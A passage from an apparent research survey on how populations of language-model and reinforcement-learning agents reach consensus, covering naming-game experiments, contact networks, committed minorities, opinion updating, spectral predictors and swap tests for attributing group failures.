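A second test, with a different naming game, was less successful. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, gave each agent a list of words and let a language model decide whether to accept a word that its partner proposed. If it accepts, both agents delete all their other words. They measured how often the model accepts a word already on its list (π) and one that is not (φ), and derived a mean-field condition for agreement between two competing words:

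3π − 2φ − 1 > 0

For 150 agents running on Phi-3, an older Microsoft model, predictions from the measured rates do not match what happened. At a temperature of 2, π is about 0.30 and φ about 0.04, so the left side is about −0.2 and the agents should not agree, but they were down to about one word each within roughly 10,000 meetings. At a temperature of 0.05, the left side is about 1.25, so the agents should agree, but they had still not done so after 175,000 meetings. The condition covers only two words in an infinite population and does not predict how quickly agents will agree, while these agents held up to 34 words each. The prompt may also have distorted the rates. It was worded as a question about whether to add the proposed word to the list, and a model that interpreted this literally would refuse a word that was already there. De Nobili and colleagues note that other wordings could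 change the numbers, but they did not test any.

Agents' measured choices sometimes resemble those of a known learning rule. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) reports an experiment in which 16 live Gemini 2.0 Flash agents chose among ten letters. Their behaviour was described well by fictitious play, in which an agent picks the best reply to its partners' recent choices. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert take this as a sign that the agents respond to what their partners do rather than to which letters have paid off. Such a rule may be enough to predict whether a population will agree, but because it treats all letters alike, the analyst still needs the measured table to predict which letter the agents will agree on.

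### Does it matter where the choices come from?

Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models in the original experiments may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the models they questioned all assumed the game had two players. The best strategy for two players is to keep the first word that matches, but if every agent in a population did that, different pairs would settle on different words and the population would never agree. They also pointed to Llama populations that abandoned an established letter, which would not be expected if the models were following a memorised script for reaching agreement.

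The reply makes simple memorisation unlikely, but it cannot rule out that training data shaped the choices. This does not affect the mean-field prediction, because the table records what a model does whatever the reason. It does matter for applying the results elsewhere, because a model trained on text about coordination games may behave differently when the same problem arises unannounced during a software project. Flint and colleagues found that collective bias still appeared and grew with group size when agents also exchanged short justifications, but they have not yet established whether reversals still occur in that setting.

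### What limits the method

The number of possible memories grows quickly with the number of options. With ten words and five rounds there are about ten billion, so nobody can measure the whole table. Analysts would have to group similar memories or fit a formula such as fictitious play, and either could erase the small asymmetries that determine which word the population agrees on.

Each population also consisted of copies of a single model. The equation could handle a mixture of models if each had its own table and set of shares, but Flint and colleagues leave this case to future work.

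The four models date from 2024 and early 2025. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to four open models, three of which were not in the earlier study, and again found that the mean-field equation matched simulations of large populations. Some word pairs in populations of the small Llama 3.2 model again had two unstable agreements. These models are no more recent than the first four, and there appear to be no published measurements of this kind for the leading models of 2026.

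Newer models may also be harder to measure. Flint and colleagues required the answer before any explanation so they could read the word probabilities at a known position. A model that reasons at length first has no single probability to read, since its choice depends on the reasoning it produces. The experimenter would have to sample complete answers, and sampling 1,000 for each of 1,365 memories would take about 1.4 million answers per word pair. QwQ-32B is a reasoning model, so its results describe what it chooses when it has to answer immediately.

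The assumption that agents meet at random is the easiest to relax, because who meets whom in the simulation can change without changing the measured table. Passaro and colleagues have done this by placing the same simulated agents on contact networks.

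## Testing whether the contact network matters for language models

Two studies published in October 2026 reached seemingly contradictory conclusions about the contact network, mostly because they used different tasks and recorded different outcomes. Both simulated large populations from measurements of how single models respond. Passaro and colleagues report that the network shapes how language-model populations reach agreement and how easily a few agents can overturn it, whereas Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, reports that the network explains almost nothing.

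### Conventions on four contact networks

Passaro and colleagues simulated 1,000 to 100,000 agents playing the naming game, using the tables of choices that Flint and colleagues had measured for four models and eleven word pairs. One population was well mixed. In another, every agent had four random neighbours. A third had a hub-dominated network with an average of 8.6 neighbours per agent, though with 10,000 agents the best-connected had up to 100. The fourth had more evenly distributed connections, with an average of 4.8 neighbours per agent.

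The network rarely changed which word won. Of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, 42 reached agreement in every run on every network, and in 40 of those the same word won most runs on every network. In the other two, both with GPT-4o, the winner depended on the network. With "she" and "he", well-mixed populations of 5,000 or more always settled on "she", but on the random network of degree 4 "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and all runs with 100,000. Chance cannot explain this reversal, because it became more consistent as the population grew.

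The speed of agreement depended much more on the network. On the random network of degree 4, QwQ populations took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long to agree as well-mixed ones, depending on the word pair. With 16 neighbours per agent they took at most 1.8 times as long, and with 256 at most 5% longer. GPT-4o and Phi-4 populations also agreed faster with more neighbours, but Llama populations showed no consistent pattern.

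Mean-field theory predicts no slowdown on this network. In the matching game with summed payoffs, the number of neighbours changes the threshold because every neighbour adds to the payoff. In the naming game, an agent meets one partner at a time, and if the links are reshuffled before every meeting, that partner is equally likely to be anyone. If all agents also have the same number of neighbours, the equation is the same as for a well-mixed population, whatever that number is. In a large population, both the slowdown and the reversal to "he" must therefore come from agents meeting the same partners repeatedly.

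### When fixed partners help

Repeated meetings can also produce agreement that a well-mixed population never reaches. Large, well-mixed Llama populations stay divided between "old" and "young". On the random network of degree 4, Llama populations agreed in every run, and 100,000 agents typically needed only 79 rounds (one round has as many meetings as there are agents). The more even network also produced agreement in every run, but more slowly. The hub-dominated network produced agreement in 7% of runs with 1,000 agents and never in larger populations.

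When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the links before every meeting, agreement disappeared in every run at every population size. The number of neighbours therefore cannot have produced the agreement. A likely explanation is that an agent with four partners and a memory of its last five meetings soon remembers only what those partners chose. Its neighbourhood then behaves like a small group, and small groups of these agents agree on a word.

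With 200 agents, the sparse network brought "less" and "more" to agreement in 87 rounds on average, compared with about 189,000 in a well-mixed group. But with 1,000 agents, only 10% of runs on the sparse network reached agreement, and with 5,000 or more, none did.

For log-linear learners, fixed neighbours had the opposite effect and made agreement harder. The mean-field prediction may therefore be wrong for a sparse network, but an analyst can't tell in which direction from sparsity alone.

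### Critical mass by position

To measure critical mass, Passaro and colleagues started 10,000 agents in full agreement on one word and made some of them committed, meaning that they always chose the other word. They then searched for the smallest committed share that overturned the convention in at least half of 200 runs. The medians over all models, word pairs and directions were:

| Position of the committed agents | Hub-dominated network | More even network |
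|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random agents | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Least-connected agents | 34.9% | 15.4% |

On the hub-dominated network, an attacker needs to control about 260 agents if they are the hubs, but about 3,500 if they are the least-connected agents. The difference comes almost entirely from how often these agents meet others. Each meeting uses a link picked at random, so an agent with 55 neighbours takes part in about 12.6 times as many meetings as the average agent, which has four or five. In the degrees that Passaro and colleagues list, the most-connected 2.6% of agents hold about 16% of all link ends, as do a random 16% of agents and the least-connected 34.9%. In all three cases, about one in six partners that an ordinary agent meets is committed.

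The advantage of hubs thus depends on how agents are paired. If each meeting paired a randomly picked agent with one of its neighbours, the best-connected agents would have only about five times as many meetings as the least connected, and an attack through them should take more agents. Passaro and colleagues tested how this rule affects the speed of agreement, but not how it affects critical mass.

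Hubs have far more meetings than other agents, but this gives them only a modest lead in reaching agreement. The least-connected agents typically took about 1.5 times as many rounds as hubs to reach a given success rate. A hub that has settled on a word still fails whenever its partner has not.

When committed agents were placed at random, the network also changed the critical mass, but the direction depended on the model. For Phi-4, the median critical mass for overturning the less favoured word fell from 26% in a well-mixed population to 10% on the random network of degree 4. For Llama, the median for overturning the favoured word rose from 24% to 31%. Flint and colleagues found that critical mass in well-mixed populations approaches the mean-field prediction as the population grows. Applying that prediction to Phi-4 agents on a sparse network would overestimate the critical mass by a factor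 of about 2.5.

The critical mass varies widely between words, which the medians don't show. When QwQ agents chose between "gay" and "straight", committed agents had to make up 99% of the population to overturn one convention but only about 1% to overturn the other, both in a well-mixed population and on the random network. Llama populations abandoned the conventions "her" and "short" without any committed agents. The agents' responses to the words can change the critical mass almost a hundredfold, compared with a several-fold change from position in the network.

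### How language models depart from averaging

Dhayalkar studied opinions about facts instead of arbitrary words. An agent's credence is the probability it gives to a claim. In classical models of opinion, an agent replaces its credence with a weighted average of its own and those it hears.

To test this, Dhayalkar showed a model a conversation in which it had apparently stated a credence, then gave it another participant's estimate and asked for an update. The model's initial credence and the other participant's estimate each took seven values, the estimate came in four wordings, and there were 45 claims: 15 true, 15 false and 15 uncertain. Including controls without the other participant's estimate, there were 73,080 exchanges across eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Dhayalkar read each resulting credence directly from the probabilities of the answer tokens, which avoids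 sampling noise.

Classical averaging makes three assumptions, and all eight models violated each of them:

| Assumption | What it requires | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Convexity | An updated credence lies between the agent's own and the other's | 22% to 68% of updates fell outside |
| Conservation | The average of the two credences stays the same when both agents update | It shifted by 0.07 to 0.25 on average |
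| Content independence | Wording makes no difference if the number is the same | Wording alone changed a population's final credence by 0.12 to 0.43 on average |

Convexity guarantees that the most extreme opinions in a group never move further apart. Dhayalkar measures departures from it with a realised weight, which is the agent's change divided by the gap between the two credences. Suppose an agent at 0.50 hears an estimate of 0.80. If it moves to 0.65, the weight is 0.15/0.30, or 0.5, which is ordinary averaging. If it moves to 0.44, the weight is −0.06/0.30, or −0.2. No average with positive weights can produce that update, because the agent's own view would need a weight of 1.2 and the other's a weight of −0.2. Between 5% and 24% of updates had negative weights, depending on the model.

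Dhayalkar calls this repulsion, but some of it is probably drift unrelated to the other agent, because models also changed their answers when simply asked to reconsider. If the agent in the example would have dropped to 0.40 by itself, then hearing 0.80 pulled it up to 0.44, and the weight is negative even though the influence was positive. Allowing for drift reduces the share of updates outside the range to between 4% and 38%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share falls from 41% to 4%.

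The average is not conserved because models lean in one direction. If two agents at 0.30 and 0.70 each move halfway toward the other, they meet at 0.50 and their average does not change. Qwen2.5-0.5B instead raised the average by about 0.25 on false claims and 0.23 on true ones. A model that gathered evidence would treat true and false claims differently, so this one was simply agreeing, whether or not the claim was true.

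The effect of wording grew as agents interacted. Simulated populations of Qwen2.5-3B with the same networks and starting credences ended with an average credence of 0.30 when agents sounded certain and 0.61 when they sounded unsure. Some differences too small to detect in a single exchange became large after 30 rounds.

### What connectivity can and cannot explain

Dhayalkar then turned each model's measured responses into an update rule and ran it with 10,000 agents on 27 networks for 30 rounds. In every round, each agent heard one random neighbour. Dhayalkar summarised each network by its average degree and its algebraic connectivity, an eigenvalue that is 0 if the network is in separate pieces and larger if it is hard to cut apart. Together, these two measures explained none of the variation in the final average credence beyond what other factors already explained. The starting credences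 and the share of committed agents explained up to 23%, depending on the model.

This result is weaker evidence against classical theory than it appears. In classical averaging, connectivity determines how quickly opinions converge, and the starting opinions determine the value they converge to. Connectivity would therefore explain none of the final average even if all three assumptions held. Stronger evidence comes from populations of the two smallest Qwen models, which ended at the same credence whether they began at an average of 0.3 or 0.7. This could not happen if the average were conserved.

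Live agents gave similar results. Dhayalkar ran 640 groups of 12 on complete, ring, star and small-world networks for eight rounds. Changing the network moved a group's final credence in false claims by at most 0.11, whereas changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

In the large simulations, populations of four of the eight models came to believe false claims. This finding rests on only two claims, that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and that humans use 10% of their brains. Average bias did not fully predict which models would fail. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B lowered their credence slightly in an average exchange about false claims, yet 83% and 88% of their runs, respectively, ended with the population believing the claim. That average covers 15 claims and weights every pair of credences equally, but a real population spends most of its time at a few of those pairs. Predicting the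 outcome therefore requires running the whole measured rule, just as predicting the winner of a naming game requires the whole table of choices.

Dhayalkar's models are small, and it is uncertain how far the results apply to larger ones. Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from newer systems in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*. They stored each agent's credence outside the language model and updated it with a formula, so the model only put credences into words and read them back. Groups of 20 agents who started at an average of 0.50 and had almost no attachment to their own views should have stayed near that average. With GPT-5.4 they did, but with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Scout, small misreadings in one direction accumulated, and the groups ended at 0.15 and 0.01 respectively.

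### Where the two studies agree

In both tasks, a population's final state depends mostly on how its agents respond. Contact networks changed the winning word in 2 of 42 cases and explained almost none of the variation in final credence. In the naming game, they did change how long agreement took and how many committed agents it took to undo it. Dhayalkar's main outcome, the average credence after 30 rounds, measures neither of these. The title is close to right about the final state, but too broad for a designer who has to worry about speed or attack.

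This should hold only if the agents' responses favour a particular destination. If they treat all options alike, the network can have more influence on whether the agents settle on one option or several. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert tested such a case with live Gemini agents that had no initial preference among the ten letters. They completed 432 runs on eight contact networks in which every agent had exactly three neighbours. At every memory length, networks with tighter clusters and longer paths kept more letters in use to the end.

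The effect of clustering on speed depended on how many meetings agents remembered. When they remembered ten, the more clustered networks settled after about 190 meetings and the less clustered ones after 615. When they remembered only two, the more clustered networks took 926 meetings and the less clustered ones 419. The clustered networks settled on several local conventions, so settling quickly was no advantage. Log-linear learners on the square grid had the same problem. Passaro and colleagues did not test for this problem, since their networks link agents at random and contain few tight clusters.

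### Can a few committed agents move the rest?

The studies conflict over the effect of committed agents. In the naming game, a large enough committed minority takes over the population. Dhayalkar held up to 10% of agents at a credence of 0.95, which moved the final average credence by at most 0.15. The share of runs that reached consensus, however, fell from 100% to 0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 91% to 17% for Qwen2.5-3B.

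Part of the gap comes from the design. A committed share of 10% is below the median critical mass of 16% that Passaro and colleagues found for random placement, and 30 rounds may be too few. Populations of Qwen2.5-0.5B also end at about 0.95 under neutral wording, so agents committed to 0.95 cannot move them further.

The consensus test also exaggerates the fragmentation. A run counts as consensus if the standard deviation of the final credences is below 0.12. If 10% of agents sit at 0.95 and all the others agree perfectly on 0.50, the standard deviation is 0.135, and the run fails. This effect cannot explain every failure, because Llama's runs also failed on the true claim, where ordinary agents also hold high credences.

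The kind of response rule may matter even more. Akbar and colleagues prove that a linear rule has no critical mass. Let f be the committed share, fixed at a credence of 1, and let b be the credence of everyone else. If an agent moves a fraction η of the way towards what it hears, then after one step

1 − b′ = (1 − ηf)(1 − b)

With η = 0.1, a committed share of 10% closes 1% of the remaining gap at each step, and a share of 20% closes 2%. A larger share closes the gap faster, but there is no threshold at which the behavior changes suddenly. If agents are also drawn back to their original opinions, they stop part of the way, at a point that shifts smoothly with f. Akbar and colleagues raised the committed share from 5% to 40% with four models and saw this smooth shift each time. Their formula updated the opinions, so the result confirms what a linear rule implies but doesn't show how language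 models would update by themselves.

Tipping requires a response that is steep in some places and flat in others. An agent that picks the word most of its recent partners used will ignore a small minority, then switch once that minority fills enough of its memory. Agents benefit from choosing this way when they are settling on a convention. On factual questions, an agent can shift its position slightly, so a gradual change is more plausible, although the rules Dhayalkar measured are not linear either.

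Small minorities also appear powerful in other live experiments with opinions. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) placed five agents with fixed extreme views among 104 in a simulated election. On a seven-point scale, average ratings moved towards the extreme by about 2.8 points with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus, but by only 0.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even if the five agents had jumped from one end of the scale to the other, they would have moved the average by less than 0.3 points, so the other agents' ratings must have moved a great deal.

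It is less clear whether the extremists caused the movement. Chen and colleagues compared final election ratings with those before any discussion, so their figure includes any drift that discussion alone would have produced. Dhayalkar, and Akbar and colleagues, show that such drift can be large. Running the same election without extremists would separate their effect from that of discussion. To settle the wider conflict, someone would have to give the same models both tasks, raise the committed share well above 16%, and continue until the population stops changing.

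### Predicting behaviour from eigenvalues

The spectral radius of a contact network gave a temperature above which Q-learners are certain to settle. Two more studies from 2026 tested whether eigenvalues can also predict problems in groups of language models that reason together, and they reached opposite results.

Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, gave copies of Qwen2.5-7B a calculation with 12 steps, each of which depended on the result of the last. In a chain, one agent did each step and passed on its answer. In a star, four agents proposed an answer at every step and a judge combined them. In a mesh, four agents saw one another's proposals, revised their own and took a majority vote. The spectral radius in this study belongs to a different matrix from the one used earlier:

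M = I + γP + γ²P² + …

P records how each agent divides its attention among the agents it is linked to, and γ = 0.9 discounts influence that travels through more links. The radius of M was 1 for the chain and 10 for the star and the mesh, which suggests that the chain should be the most stable. Over 100 trials, the chain's total error averaged 2,094, compared with 1,184 for the star and 1,241 for the mesh.

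The radius describes what happens to one disturbance that keeps circulating. In a chain, influence only travels forward, so nothing can circulate and the radius is 1. But every agent adds a new error, and these errors accumulate. If they are independent with typical size σ, the total error after t steps is about σ√t. Averaging four proposals at each step divides each new error by √4 = 2, which also halves the total. The chain's error was 1.77 times that of the star and 1.69 times that of the mesh. If copies of the same model tend slightly to make the same mistakes, that would explain why the benefit was smaller than twofold. A correlation of about 0.09 between their errors is enough to explain the star's result.

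The radius of M was unlikely to predict much, because it is 1/(1 − γ), or 10, whenever every agent listens to at least one other, and so is the same for a star and a mesh. Parks and Alharthi propose a corrected version that accounts for the averaging, and they report that it ranks the networks correctly. By their formula, however, it is 1 for the chain and at least 5 for the star and the mesh, which is still the wrong order. The comparison also favours the star and the mesh, which used 60 and 96 model calls per trial, while the chain used 12.

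Khan and Dey (2026), in *Certifying Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems via Koopman Spectral Analysis*, had more success with the spectral gap, which they use to predict how long a group takes to agree. They recorded a group's discussions and fitted a matrix that predicts each round from the one before. The largest eigenvalue below 1 in absolute value, λ, gives the share of the most persistent disagreement that survives each round, and the gap is 1 − |λ|. Disagreement should fall to 5% of its initial size within

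ln(20)/(−ln|λ|)

rounds. For λ = 0.881 this is 24. The groups in that test took about 13 rounds on average, so the estimate was cautious. Across 24 settings with 8 to 32 agents, predicted and observed times had a correlation of 0.93 on logarithmic scales.

The agents were lists of numbers, not language models. They moved towards one another and gave more weight to those already similar to themselves. In a separate comparison on the same 24 settings, Khan and Dey calculated a gap from the network and the update rate alone, ignoring this preference for similar agents. The correlation fell to 0.75, and the predicted deadline was too short in half the settings. When they strengthened the preference on a fixed configuration, the gap shrank from about 0.10 to 0.02 and agreement took far longer.

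Both results can hold because Khan and Dey predicted how soon agents agree, while Parks and Alharthi measured how far the answer was from the truth, and a group can agree quickly on a wrong answer. The radius of M depends only on the contact network, whereas a gap estimated from recorded behaviour also reflects how the agents respond. Recordings of a few discussions are therefore likely to help a designer predict how soon agents will agree better than the network diagram would, though Khan and Dey have not yet tried their method on live language models.

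## Deciding whether the structure or the agents are at fault

When a group fails, its designer can change the agents, the interaction structure or both, but cannot tell from the failed run alone which change would help. The designer can find out with a swap test, which involves changing the agents and the structure separately and recording the outcome of every combination.

### How to run a swap test

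1. Test an agent alone, against scripted partners whose choices never change, and check that it learns the best reply.
2. Run the same agents under another interaction structure.
3. Run other agents under the original structure and under the new one.
4. Work out what the agents would achieve without any interaction.
5. Repeat every combination with many random seeds.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the second step to groups of language models. Its experiments change only features such as the communication structure, the incentives or the mix of agents, and keep the agents' roles, prompts and objectives fixed. This can show that interaction produces a failure, but the third step is also needed to find out whether other agents would have avoided it.

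Testing the same learning agents in a new structure can mean either moving the trained networks there or training the same algorithm there from scratch. Moved networks may fail only because they learned their habits with other partners, like the two driving models of Hammond and colleagues that pulled over to opposite sides. Training from scratch avoids this problem, but it tests the learning algorithm rather than the networks that failed. Moving the networks is the better test for a system already in use, and retraining is better for one still being designed.

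The new structure should differ from the old one in only one respect. For example, if agents add up their payoffs, giving them more neighbours also makes their choices less random, so a test of the wiring has to keep the number of neighbours fixed.

The baseline without interaction depends on the task. It may be the agreement agents would reach by tossing coins, the probability that independent agents all succeed, or the drift in a language model's answer when someone simply asks it to reconsider.

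### Reading the results

With two sets of agents and two structures, the results form a two-by-two table:

| Combinations that fail | Likely source of the failure |
|---|---|
| The original agents under both structures | The agents |
| Both sets of agents under the original structure | The structure |
| Only the original agents under the original structure | The combination |
| All four | The task itself, or alternatives too similar to the originals |

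The log-linear learners with four neighbours provide an example. Their long-run agreement levels, from the thresholds calculated earlier, are:

| Temperature | Square grid | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 1.3 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 1.6 | 0 | 0 |

Any two rows make a two-by-two table. In the rows for T = 1 and T = 1.3, only the agents at T = 1.3 on the grid fail. Rewiring the grid into a random network adds 0.02 to the agreement level at T = 1 and 0.66 at T = 1.3. The difference between these two gains, 0.64, is the interaction effect. If it were zero, the effects of wiring and temperature would add up, and one number would be enough to describe each.

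The rows for 1.3 and 1.6 show why the experimenter has to fill in all four cells. With the grid at T = 1.6 as the starting point, rewiring alone leaves agreement at 0, and so does lowering the temperature to 1.3, but doing both raises it to 0.66. Someone who tried only single changes would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

Agents at T = 1.6 are more random than those at T = 1 and fail on both test networks, which suggests that the agents are at fault, but only on those networks. On a random network with ten neighbours per agent and summed payoffs, the threshold is 4.48, so the same agents would agree easily.

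Testing these agents alone would not reveal a defect either. An agent facing four neighbours that always choose A picks A 98% of the time at T = 1, 96% at T = 1.3 and 92% at T = 1.6. Individual performance declines gradually while the group's agreement collapses, so there is no obvious pass mark for identifying agents that can agree as a group.

A grid whose agents start with choices made by coin toss can stay divided into large blocks for a long time even at T = 1, so some runs should start with nearly all agents on A to test whether the agreement lasts. Estimating the interaction effect takes more runs than comparing two success rates, because it combines the errors of four measurements. If each combination succeeds in about half its runs, 20 seeds per combination give a typical error of 0.16 for the difference between two success rates and 0.22 for the interaction effect. Reducing the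 interaction effect's error to 0.16 takes 40 seeds per combination.

### Language models in five communication structures

*AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a swap test with language models. It ran four models on 900 tasks in software and data engineering, using five communication structures. In one group of tasks, a single agent receives an identifier that has to reach the end of the line unchanged. For example, one agent passes on the name of a verified software image, and another agent names a different image. A third then merges their work into a complete configuration file that omits the verified image. The file looks fine, so a check of the final output would miss the loss.

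The score is the distance the identifier travels as a share of the longest possible distance. Qwen-3.5-35B averaged 94%, GPT-4.1 mini 80% and Llama 3.1 8B 63%. The structure mattered about as much as the model, explaining 7% to 40% of the variance depending on the model. GPT-4.1 mini scored at least 96% where agents could reach one another directly, 78% in branching trees and 50% where branches merged.

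An agent that merges several inputs tends to drop information that only one of them contains. Per step, Qwen lost the identifier five times as often in merging structures as in chains. For Llama the ratio was only 1.6, because it lost information in every structure. In the two-by-two table, three of the models fail mainly when combined with a merging structure, while Llama's result looks more like a weakness of the agent.

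The comparison between structures is less reliable than the comparison between models. Mazumder and colleagues ran each task only under the structure it was designed for, so differences between structures may partly reflect differences between tasks. They balanced the subject and difficulty of the tasks, and they argue that forcing a task into an unsuitable structure would itself cause failures. That worry is reasonable, but running some of the merging tasks as chains would still be the most direct check. The high scores for direct contact are also partly a result of the measure, since the identifier has hardly any distance to travel.

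Records of existing systems show a similar pattern. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) reports that the types of failure in language-model teams differ between communication structures far more than chance would explain (chi-squared = 409.9). Layered pipelines tended to lose information along the way, whereas agents that wrote to a shared board tended to reinterpret earlier entries. The large chi-squared value shows that an association exists, but not that it is strong, because the value also grows with the number of records. The records also can't show what caused the failures, because teams with different structures usually differ in other ways.

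### When blame is meaningful

At T = 1.3 on the grid, either less random agents or different wiring would have prevented the failure. The agents' randomness and the grid wiring were each a cause in the ordinary sense that the failure would not have happened without it, but neither was enough to produce the failure by itself.

The shares of blame assigned to the structure and the agents do not identify the cause of a failure, because they change with the comparison chosen, even when the failed population is the same. Moving from the grid at T = 1.3 to the random network at T = 1 raises agreement from 0 to 0.93. Averaged over the two possible orders of making the changes, lowering the temperature contributes 0.59 and rewiring contributes 0.34, so the agents seem to bear 63% of the blame. If the comparison agents have a temperature of 1.2 instead of 1, they reach 0.79 on the random network and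 still 0 on the grid, and the agents' share of the blame falls below 10%.

It makes sense to blame one part when it departs from an agreed standard. If the specification limited the temperature to 1 and someone deployed the agents at 1.3, the agents are at fault, even though rewiring would also have fixed the problem. It also makes sense to blame an agent for a defect that appears even when the agent is alone.

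If no standard or defect settles whether the structure or the agents are at fault, the choice of fix should depend on how much effort each one takes and on its expected consequences over the system's life. The consequences matter because an easy fix can hide a weakness that returns later. For example, agents that agree only because of a favourable network may fail when someone reuses them elsewhere. Improving the agents is probably worth the effort if they will work in many networks, whereas the network deserves the attention if it will host many kinds of agents.

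### Tracing a failure to one agent

Sometimes one agent fails and causes the others to fail, and then looking for the agent at fault is the right approach. Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, developed a two-stage method for finding the agent that failed first.

The first stage tests each agent for fragility by altering its observations slightly and measuring how far the effect on its policy departs from a linear prediction. A departure well above the agent's normal range triggers an alarm, and the first agent to trigger one becomes the suspect. But the suspect may only be the agent most sensitive to a fault that began elsewhere. The second stage therefore uses a critic, a neural network that estimates an agent's future reward from the actions of all agents. The critic's derivatives show whose actions affect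 the suspect most and whether the effect is accelerating, and the search follows these influences back to their source.

In one episode, Shefin and colleagues attacked the fourth of five agents from step 5 to step 8 by making it act badly. The second agent raised the first alarm, at step 7, and the search correctly traced it back to the fourth. Across all their tests, on teams of three or five agents, the first alarm alone identified the attacked agent in 84.0% to 99.1% of episodes, depending on the task and learning algorithm. With the search, accuracy was 88.2% to 99.4%.

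These are good results for a team with one faulty member, but every test had exactly one, because the researchers put it there. The experiments do not show what the method would report for identical agents that fail together, as on the grid at T = 1.3, where there is no culprit to find. Even with a known culprit, the damage depended on the rest of the group. The same attack usually caused longer instability when the critic showed that the other agent was sensitive to it, in 54.5% to 82.4% of paired comparisons. (Chance would give 50%.)

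Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, look for the set of agents whose failure would hurt the group most. Trying every possible set is impractical in a large population, so they use a mean-field shortcut. They train a network to estimate an agent's reward from whether an attacker controls that agent and what share of the population the attacker controls. They then add agents to the set one at a time, each time choosing the one that lowers the estimated reward most.

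Li and colleagues' method of selecting which agents to control did more damage than any of the five other methods they tried in 17 of 18 tasks. In a simulated battle with 144 agents, the group's reward was 731 when 18 random agents were controlled, 693 when the 18 with the most links were controlled, and 505 when the set chosen by their method was controlled. The most vulnerable agents in the battle stood on the side facing the enemy, and in a taxi simulation they were near the centre, where most passengers were.

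An agent's vulnerability seems to depend largely on its position in the network, but its number of links predicts vulnerability poorly. An experimenter could test this by swapping two agents. If the vulnerability stays with the position, a better agent there may not help much, and the designer should protect the position or divide its work among several agents.

### Warnings before and during a failure

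In November 2026, Gross and colleagues published a method that tests for disagreement between agents instead of looking for a faulty one. Agents that share a reward should expect about the same future reward from the same situation, so the method takes each agent's highest action value, adds up the differences between all pairs, and gives a warning if the sum exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that about 10% of all episodes start with a warning.

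They then ran 5,000 episodes in each of four settings and counted roughly the lowest-scoring 5% as failures. In Simple Spread, two agents have to cover two landmarks without colliding. In Knight Wizard Zombies, a knight fights zombies and a wizard heals.

| Task | Agents' networks | Warning at the start | Only later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread | Separate | 22.3% | 59.5% | 18.2% |
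| Simple Spread | Shared | 16.3% | 9.9% | 73.8% |
| Knight Wizard Zombies | Separate | 6.0% | 31.2% | 62.8% |
| Knight Wizard Zombies | Shared | 10.7% | 3.8% | 85.4% |

A warning at the start of an episode is informative only in Simple Spread, because 10% of all episodes start with one anyway. Later warnings help only when the agents have separate networks. With a shared network, the values differ only because the agents observe different things, and successful episodes produce warnings about as often as failed ones.

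Even in the best setting, a warning is weak evidence of failure. With separate networks in Simple Spread, 82% of failures had a warning at some point, but so did 38% of the other episodes. Because failures are rare, only about 240 of the roughly 2,000 episodes with a warning failed. The method is therefore better suited to choosing which episodes to test first than to stopping a running system.

The warnings also don't show whether the structure or the agents are at fault. Collisions, an obvious sign of poor coordination, occurred in 48% of failures and 22% of other episodes in that setting, so about half the failures involved no collision. A designer could run a swap test from the starting positions that produce warnings, replacing one agent at a time.

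### When the mixture is the problem

Some groups fail although each kind of agent does well among its own kind. Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026), in *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, study a well-mixed population in which agents differ only in their attitude to risk. Each agent receives the following payoffs:

| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B |
|---|---|---|
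| **Agent chooses A** | 4 | 0 |
| **Agent chooses B** | 3 | 2 |

Everyone would do best if all chose A, but B is safer. An agent values an uncertain payoff Z at

(1/β) ln E[exp(βZ)]

where E is the average over possible partners. A positive β gives more weight to high payoffs and a negative β more weight to low ones. As β approaches 0, the formula gives the ordinary average.

Suppose 30% of the agents are risk-seeking (β = 2) and choose A, while the other 70% are risk-averse (β = −0.5) and choose B. The risk-seeking agents value A at 3.4 and B at 2.5, whereas the risk-averse agents value A at 0.6 and B at 2.25, so no agent wants to switch. Agents choosing A earn an average of 1.2 and those choosing B earn 2.3, which gives a population average of 1.97. This is slightly less than the 2 that everyone would get from agreeing on B and about half the 4 from agreeing on A.

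Mohammadi and colleagues prove that, in the long run, a large population of this kind spends nearly all its time in the divided state if agents make rare mistakes. With 100 agents, three mistakes can move the population from agreement on B to the divided state, but returning takes 28. A population of only risk-seeking agents would settle on A, and one of only risk-averse agents on B. Testing either kind with copies of itself would therefore reveal no problem. When a system will contain several kinds of agents, the third step of a swap test has to include mixtures of them.

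Mixtures also matter when a designer introduces a change gradually. Agents that compare average payoffs settle on B in the long run. Making fewer than about 4% of them risk-seeking, with β = 2, has no lasting effect. Between 4% and one third, the population divides and the average payoff falls below 2. Above one third, everyone moves to A and earns 4. The average never falls below 1.92, but the loss falls on the converted agents, who earn 0.67 each instead of 2 when they are one sixth of the population. A designer who tried the change on a tenth of the agents would see worse results and might abandon it, although it works at 34%. The proofs do not establish how long the population takes to reach these outcomes.

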